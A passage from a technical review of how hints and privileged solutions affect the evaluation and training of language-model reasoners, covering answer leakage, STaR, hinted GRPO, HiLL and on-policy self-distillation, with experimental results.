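| Average length of benchmark report | 172 words | 328 words |
| Average number of files changed | 3.48 | 2.92 |
| Share from the Sphinx project | 21.8% | 8.2% |
| Share from the scikit-learn project | 5.9% | 19.4% |

Longer reports are more likely to name a file and may also describe the bug better. The results after exclusion therefore apply mainly to short reports, not to the benchmark as a whole.

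Exclusion also made the results less precise. GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the remaining benchmark reports and 61% of the controls. The 95% confidence interval for this 10-point gap runs from −3 to +23, so the gap could be due to chance. With all 199 pairs and similar variation, the margin of error would have been about 9 points instead of 13.

Yang and colleagues ran the models only on the 100 remaining pairs, so their results don't show how much the leaks would have raised accuracy. They could have estimated this by running the models on every pair and reporting the scores before and after exclusion, though part of any difference would reflect the change in the sample.

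When a corrected score drops, leakage may not be the only cause. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found that 37 of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified gave the solution in their text or discussion. After corrections, the score of an agent based on GPT-4 fell from 22.4% to 10.0%, but the corrections also removed incorrect fixes. Even if the agent had solved all 37 leaking tasks, they would account for only 7.4 of the 12.4 points lost.

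### What a result should include

A guided score is hard to interpret without information about the comparison and the leaks. Anyone reporting one should include:

- the unaided score, from new attempts, with the same number of attempts and sampling settings that don't hold it back
- the score with mismatched guidance or generic advice
- the share of problems with at least one leak, as well as the share of hints that leak
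- the definition of a leak, what the reviewer saw and an estimate of how many leaks it misses
- the guided gain after removing leaking problems from both scores, with a description of how the removed problems differ from the rest
- accuracy over all the problems, counting invalid outputs as wrong and including problems that the solver got right unaided.

The writer should also produce the guidance more than once. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) describes agents that write "playbooks" of advice for themselves as they work. On the AppWorld benchmark, an agent scored 78.4% without a playbook. With playbooks from three separate runs of the same method, it scored 82.5%, 58.9% and 30.0%. Retesting the same playbook changed the score by at most 5 points, so most of the variation came from differences between the playbooks. A researcher who stopped after the first run would have reported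 a gain of 4.1 points, although the playbooks from the other two runs lowered the score by 19.5 and 48.4 points.

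## What answer-bearing guidance does to models trained with it

A model trained with guidance that leaks answers may practise finishing solutions whose hard part came from the guidance, and then be unable to produce that part alone. The leaked answers don't directly raise the model's test score, because researchers test it without guidance on other problems.

A solver that trains on the bead problem with the hint "The three chances are 4/32, 3/32 and 2/32" practices adding fractions but gets no practice at noticing that exactly two draws must be green.

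### Explaining an answer the model already has

In 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), an early method that trained models on explanations of answers they had failed to find. The model writes a rationale and an answer for each training question, and STaR keeps the rationales that end in the right answer. When the model gets a question wrong, STaR gives it the right answer as a hint and asks for another rationale, a step called *rationalisation*. If the new rationale reaches the answer, STaR adds it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had worked from the question alone.

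Rationalisation let the model learn from questions it couldn't solve. With GPT-J, a small model, it raised accuracy on a set of commonsense questions from 68.8% to 72.5%, but on GSM8K only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

STaR checks only the final answer, so explanations with faulty reasoning can end up in the training data. A model given the answer to the bead problem, 9/32, might write "There are three equally likely orders, each with a chance of 3/32, so the answer is 9/32." The orders aren't equally likely, but the final answer is correct, so STaR would train the model on this explanation.

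### Adding a hint when every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning with hints also targets problems that the model never solves. One round goes like this:

1. The solver attempts a problem eight times and fails every time, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce.
2. A writer with access to the reference solution supplies a hint.
3. The solver makes eight new attempts with the hint in view. Suppose three succeed.
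4. The mean reward is now 0.375. GRPO gives each correct attempt a weight of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77, so training makes solutions like the correct ones more likely.

Unlike STaR, this procedure keeps the hint in the input during the update in step 4. Training therefore raises the chance of a good solution when the hint is present. Any improvement without the hint has to come indirectly, through the network that handles both inputs.

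Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 4,500 very hard problems and got better results when they kept the hint during the update than when they deleted it first, even though deleting it seems an obvious way to train the model to solve problems without hints. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 59.2% with the hint kept and 56.5% with it deleted. They argue that deleting the hint makes the update treat the attempts as ones the model would have made unaided, which they are not.

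### HiLL and reliance on the hint

Xia and colleagues call their method HiLL (Hint Learning for Reinforcement Learning). It tries to predict which successes will carry over to the problem without the hint. For each problem on which every attempt failed, the writer, a 4-billion-parameter model, produces four candidate hints, and the solver makes eight attempts with each. HiLL then measures the *hint reliance* of each correct attempt:

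reliance = log P(attempt given problem and hint) − log P(attempt given problem alone)

To calculate reliance, the solver processes the finished attempt twice, once with the hint and once without, and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word). A reliance of 0 means the attempt was equally likely with or without the hint, and 4.6 means the hint made it about 100 times as likely.

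Let ρ be the expected reliance of correct attempts, p_h the success rate with the hint and p the success rate without it. Xia and colleagues prove that

ρ = log(p_h / p) + D

where D measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct solutions. D is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it can't be negative. It follows that

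p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ)

If the solver succeeds half the time with a hint and ρ is 2, its unaided success rate must be at least 6.8%. If ρ is 5, that minimum drops to 0.3%.

This bound describes the solver before the update. Low reliance shows that the solver could already have sometimes found these solutions on its own, which makes it plausible that reinforcing them will help, but the proof doesn't cover what happens after training.

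HiLL rewards the writer for hints that produce a mixture of successes and failures without much reliance:

R = [1 − p_h⁸ − (1 − p_h)⁸] × e^(−max(r, 0)/0.3)

Here r is the average reliance per token. A hint that breaks the rules, for instance by leaking the answer, earns −0.2 instead.

The first factor in HiLL's reward removes the usual incentive to state the answer. In RLAD, the writer's reward rises with the solver's success rate, but in HiLL a hint gets no reward if all eight attempts succeed. A hint that leads to four successes scores 0.99 on this factor.

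The second factor is worse at catching leaks. If a leaked number makes one token of a 1,000-token solution 100 times as likely and changes nothing else, reliance per token rises by only 0.0046, which lowers the reward by about 1.5%. The factor mainly penalises hints that change the solution throughout, and some of the changes it penalises are only in wording. Xia and colleagues left out the phrase "Here is a hint to help you" because it led the solver to write things like "Given the hint", which raised reliance.

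| Average accuracy without hints (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, other subjects | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without hints | 21.9 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| Self-hinting (Liao and colleagues) | 23.9 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 48.6 |
| HiLL without the reliance factor | 23.7 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 35.3 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

The reliance factor added 0.9 points in mathematics for one model and 1.5 for the other. With the factor, reliance stayed low during training instead of climbing steadily, and the writer produced shorter hints with fewer formulas. Xia and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each method and give no repeated runs, so differences of this size could partly be luck. But the factor helped both models, inside and outside mathematics, and at all three strengths they tried on Llama. A training step took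 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as one without hints.

Low reliance doesn't mean that a hint keeps the answer hidden. One training problem gives a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14, and asks for the shorter diagonal. The full version of HiLL produced a hint that mentions a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and promises "a result just above 25". The diagonal is exactly 25. (The side of length 14 covers 10 units horizontally and √96 vertically, so the diagonal is √(23² + 96) = √625.)

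The hint writer's instructions forbid specific numerical values, yet HiLL accepted a hint that almost states the answer. One in eight attempts succeeded with that hint. Without the reliance factor, the writer explained how to construct the triangle and which theorem to apply, without estimating the result, and four of eight attempts succeeded.

### How much a hint should give away

Liao and colleagues use three strengths of hint, and one problem shows how they differ. It asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. Those numbers equal b + 7 and 9b + 7.

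The weakest hint is to rewrite both numbers in terms of b. The strongest hint gives both expressions and the next two steps, which are to subtract 9(b + 7) from 9b + 7, leaving a constant that b + 7 must divide, and then to list the constant's divisors. The solver still has to find that the constant is −56, that b + 7 must be 28 or 56, and that 21 + 49 = 70, but this is much less work than the original problem requires.

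If decisive steps spoiled the training, the strongest hints should have produced the weakest models, but they didn't.

| Average accuracy after 200 steps, tested without hints (%) | Weakest hints | Medium hints | Strongest hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints written once, before training | 55.6 | 54.9 | 57.0 |
| New hints written throughout training | 56.7 | 56.4 | 57.1 |

Training on the same problems without hints gave 54.1%. The best approach was to start with no hint and increase the strength only until an attempt succeeded. In longer runs, this reached 59.2%, compared with 58.3% for always using medium hints. The instructions forbid stating the final answer at any hint strength, but Liao and colleagues do not report checking whether the hints complied.

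*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) extends the comparison to hints that reveal the answer. Its method, NuRL, worked best with abstract hints and produced weaker models with answer-revealing ones. Hints helped most when they were introduced only after ordinary training had stopped improving the model, and only on problems it still couldn't solve.

A solver trains badly when it is given the answer, possibly because it is rewarded for copying, or because it succeeds so often that there are few failures to compare with its successes. At a success rate of 98%, eight attempts have only a 15% chance of including a failure. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that a hint can supply much of the method without harming training, but that stating the answer is a poor use of a training problem.

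### Learning from a teacher that has the solution

Reinforcement learning gives a whole attempt a single reward. *On-policy self-distillation* gives feedback on every token instead. Researchers call the solver in training the *student*, and its *teacher* is usually a frozen copy of the same model with privileged information. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, describe the steps:

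1. The student attempts a problem, having seen only the problem.
2. The teacher receives the problem, the reference solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing. At each position in the attempt, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. Training adjusts the student to reduce the difference between its probabilities and the teacher's.

The usual loss for an attempt of T tokens is

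L = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ min( qₜ(v) log[qₜ(v) / pₜ(v)], τ )

Here pₜ(v) and qₜ(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v at position t. The cap τ limits how much any one token can contribute. Without it, the inner sum would be the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

Suppose the student has written "the number of green beads drawn must be", and the only possible continuations are "one" and "two". The student gives "two" a probability of 40%, and the teacher gives it 90%. Without a cap, the loss at this position is 0.9 log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55, and training makes "two" more likely.

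The student never receives the solution, so it can't copy from it. But the teacher's probabilities depend on the solution, so they can still pass information about it to the student. A teacher given a solution containing "9/32" might assign a high probability to that number before the student's working supports it.

### Five levels of information for the teacher

Tian and colleagues varied only what the teacher received: a full solution, a named strategy, a framing that names no method, a problem category or the bare answer. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters for 200 steps. During training, the students wrote short attempts with thinking disabled, and the teacher scored them with thinking enabled. They then tested the models with thinking enabled on 90 competition problems, with 12 attempts at each.

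| Average accuracy (%) | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.93 | 60.28 | 62.13 |
| Full solution | 43.89 | 63.43 | 66.67 |
| Named strategy | 40.83 | 64.07 | 68.24 |
| Framing without a method | 42.78 | 64.81 | 66.85 |
| Problem category | 43.61 | 64.63 | 67.22 |
| Answer only | 42.13 | 63.61 | 66.76 |

Full solutions did best at 1.7B, but framings beat them by 1.39 points at 4B, and named strategies beat them by 1.57 points at 8B. The bare answer came within 0.2 points of the full solution at the two larger sizes but trailed it by 1.76 points at the smallest. Tian and colleagues suggest that a weak teacher may need the worked steps because it can't reconstruct them, while those steps may tie a stronger teacher's feedback too closely to one method.

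The leads are small. A single problem changes the average by 1.1 points, and each figure combines the best checkpoint's score on each of three tests. When Tian and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, the framing's lead at 4B fell to 0.71 points. The category's lead averaged 0.96 points and was positive in every run. They ran the named strategies and bare answers only once, so the 1.57-point lead is the least certain of these results.

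Leaks probably don't explain the advantage of the shorter guidance. The audit found almost no leaks in the categories, yet they still beat full solutions at both larger sizes. More fundamentally, full solutions and bare answers contain the answer by design, so leaked answers could hardly have given the other three kinds of guidance an advantage over them.

### The case that solutions teach shortcuts

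A teacher with the solution may encourage habits that suit only someone who already knows the answer. Robert and Qader trace this to a quantity much like hint reliance. At each token, the solution changes the teacher's log probability by

log P(token given problem, solution and text so far) − log P(token given problem and text so far)

Giving a model the answer tends to raise the probability of tokens that the solution makes predictable and lower that of words such as "wait" and "maybe", since a model that has the answer needn't hesitate. HiLL penalises hints that cause large shifts like these, whereas self-distillation trains the student to reproduce them. At test time, though, hesitation is often how a model catches a mistake or tries another approach.

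Robert and Qader cite several experiments in support. Kaur and colleagues found that privileged information lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms. In an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model was right slightly more often on a single attempt, but its attempts became less varied.

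Yu and colleagues varied the extra information given to a strong teacher model as it trained a weaker student. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the student scored 59.5% when the teacher was given the final answer, 63.0% when the teacher was given no extra information, and 71.3% when the teacher was given hints that listed the steps without carrying them out.

From results like these, Robert and Qader derive the rule that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it at test time. In their example from robotics, a driving program with an exact map of its surroundings successfully taught a second program that had only a camera, because the camera images contained the information the first program got from the map. By this rule, a method is fairly safe to give a teacher, and a bare answer is the riskiest thing to give it.

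One proposed remedy, Purified OPSD, resembles a recovery test. It gives the teacher the answer without the problem to find which predictions come from the answer alone, then removes that part from the student's training signal.

The five-level experiment only partly fits the rule. At the larger sizes, students did well when their teachers were given methods or categories, but also when their teachers were given only the answers. The students in the answer-only group finished 3.3 and 4.6 points above the untrained models. Tian and colleagues didn't train a student whose teacher had no guidance, so these gains might not have come from the answers.

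### Taking the solution away

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, compared teachers that had the answer with teachers that didn't. A thinking-enabled teacher can give useful feedback to a student with thinking disabled even if neither has the solution. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 1.8 points when the teacher had no reference, 1.7 when it had the answer to a different problem, 2.4 when it had the right answer and 3.1 when it had a polished solution.

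Distillation with the polished solution therefore scored about 1.3 points higher than distillation without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.4. That difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of reference tested. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, full reasoning traces added a clearer 2.0 points after 50 steps, but by step 100 all the SmolLM3 students scored below the untrained model.

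The solution's content had some effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a real solution with text of the same length about another problem, Qwen's accuracy fell by about two points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether suppressed hesitation causes the loss of accuracy. The teachers did make words such as "wait" and "check" less likely, but when they removed those words from the loss, the students used them about as often as before and were no more accurate. The kind of attempt the student made in training did matter. With the same solutions, short attempts with thinking disabled led to gains, while long attempts with thinking enabled led to losses. This fits the harm that Kaur and colleagues found in thinking models, although most of each longer response also fell outside the part the loss covered.

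Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3 models on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested them with thinking disabled.

| Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks (%) | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.3 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Teacher without thinking, correct solution | 24.4 | 37.3 | 59.5 |
| Teacher without thinking, another problem's solution | 34.3 | 44.5 | 67.6 |
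| Teacher with thinking, correct solution | 36.1 | 57.5 | 59.4 |
| Teacher with thinking, no solution | 32.0 | 48.5 | 60.3 |

Another problem's solution worked better than the right one at every model size when the teacher couldn't think. With a thinking teacher, the right solution helped the two smaller models, by 4 and 9 points, but not the largest. On science problems, the thinking teacher's solution gave no consistent benefit at any size. Each condition had only one training run, but a 9-point difference probably means that solutions sometimes matter.

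### Moving away from the teacher

He, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* that self-distillation often works because the student moves away from its teacher. They disabled thinking throughout and tested on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Without a cap in the loss, the student moved towards the teacher and got worse. Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%, and its average response shrank from 3,900 tokens to 2,500.

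With a cap of one ten-millionth, Qwen3-8B instead rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, and its responses grew from 5,800 tokens to about 13,200. Its probabilities also moved further from the teacher's, even though the loss is meant to bring them closer.

The bead example shows how a cap can do this. The term for "two" is 0.9 log(0.9/0.4), or 0.73, which is far above the cap, so it is held constant and small changes to the student don't affect it. Only the term for "one" still changes. It equals 0.1 log(0.1/p), where p is the student's probability of "one", and it shrinks as p rises. Training therefore makes "one" *more* likely, although the teacher gives "two" a probability of 0.9.

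The size of the cap can determine whether the student moves towards the teacher or away from it. If the teacher gave "two" 42% and the student 40%, the term would be 0.02. A cap of 0.05, which Tian and colleagues used for their two smaller models, would not change the term, and the student would move towards the teacher. A cap of one ten-millionth would still limit the term and push the student away.

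To test their explanation, He and colleagues designed a loss that moves the student away from a teacher given the solution. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 13.8% to 41.0% at 1.7B, from 23.1% to 67.1% at 4B, and from 26.5% to 73.8% at 8B. It still reached 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5% when the teacher was given solutions to unrelated problems. They conclude that these teachers are "thinking switches" that affect how long a student reasons without changing its knowledge. With a stronger version of the loss, every response hit the 32,000-token limit by step 60, and accuracy was zero.

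Tian and colleagues ran the untrained models on the same test with thinking enabled and got 49.7%, 75.0% and 75.3%, higher than the new loss achieved at any size. This makes the gains less impressive, because the new loss seems to have recovered reasoning that the models could already do.

Shrestha and Tessier found the same pattern at 8B parameters. On three competition tests, training with a thinking teacher and the correct solution raised average accuracy from 19.3% to 49.9% with thinking disabled, but only from 62.5% to 64.5% with thinking enabled. The same training without the solution gave 64.4% with thinking enabled.

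The cap may also explain some of the disagreement about solutions. Shrestha and Tessier used a cap of one ten-millionth with the teacher that couldn't think, and 0.06 with the one that could. The correct solution did worse than an unrelated one only under the tiny cap, where training probably pushed the student away from the teacher. If so, moving away from a teacher that had the correct solution left the student worse off than moving away from one that had an unrelated solution, which is weak evidence about whether the correct solution's contents could be taught.

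The same difference might explain the conflicting results on abstract hints. With the tiny cap, Shrestha and Tessier's 8B model scored 31.1% on AIME 2024 after training with abstract hints and 61.1% with full solutions, whereas Tian and colleagues found that abstract guidance did slightly better. A short hint may change the teacher's predictions too little to give the student much to move away from, but that doesn't obviously explain why the bare answer, which is even shorter, reached 66.7%. Shrestha and Tessier also changed the cap and the teacher's thinking together, so their comparison can't separate their effects.
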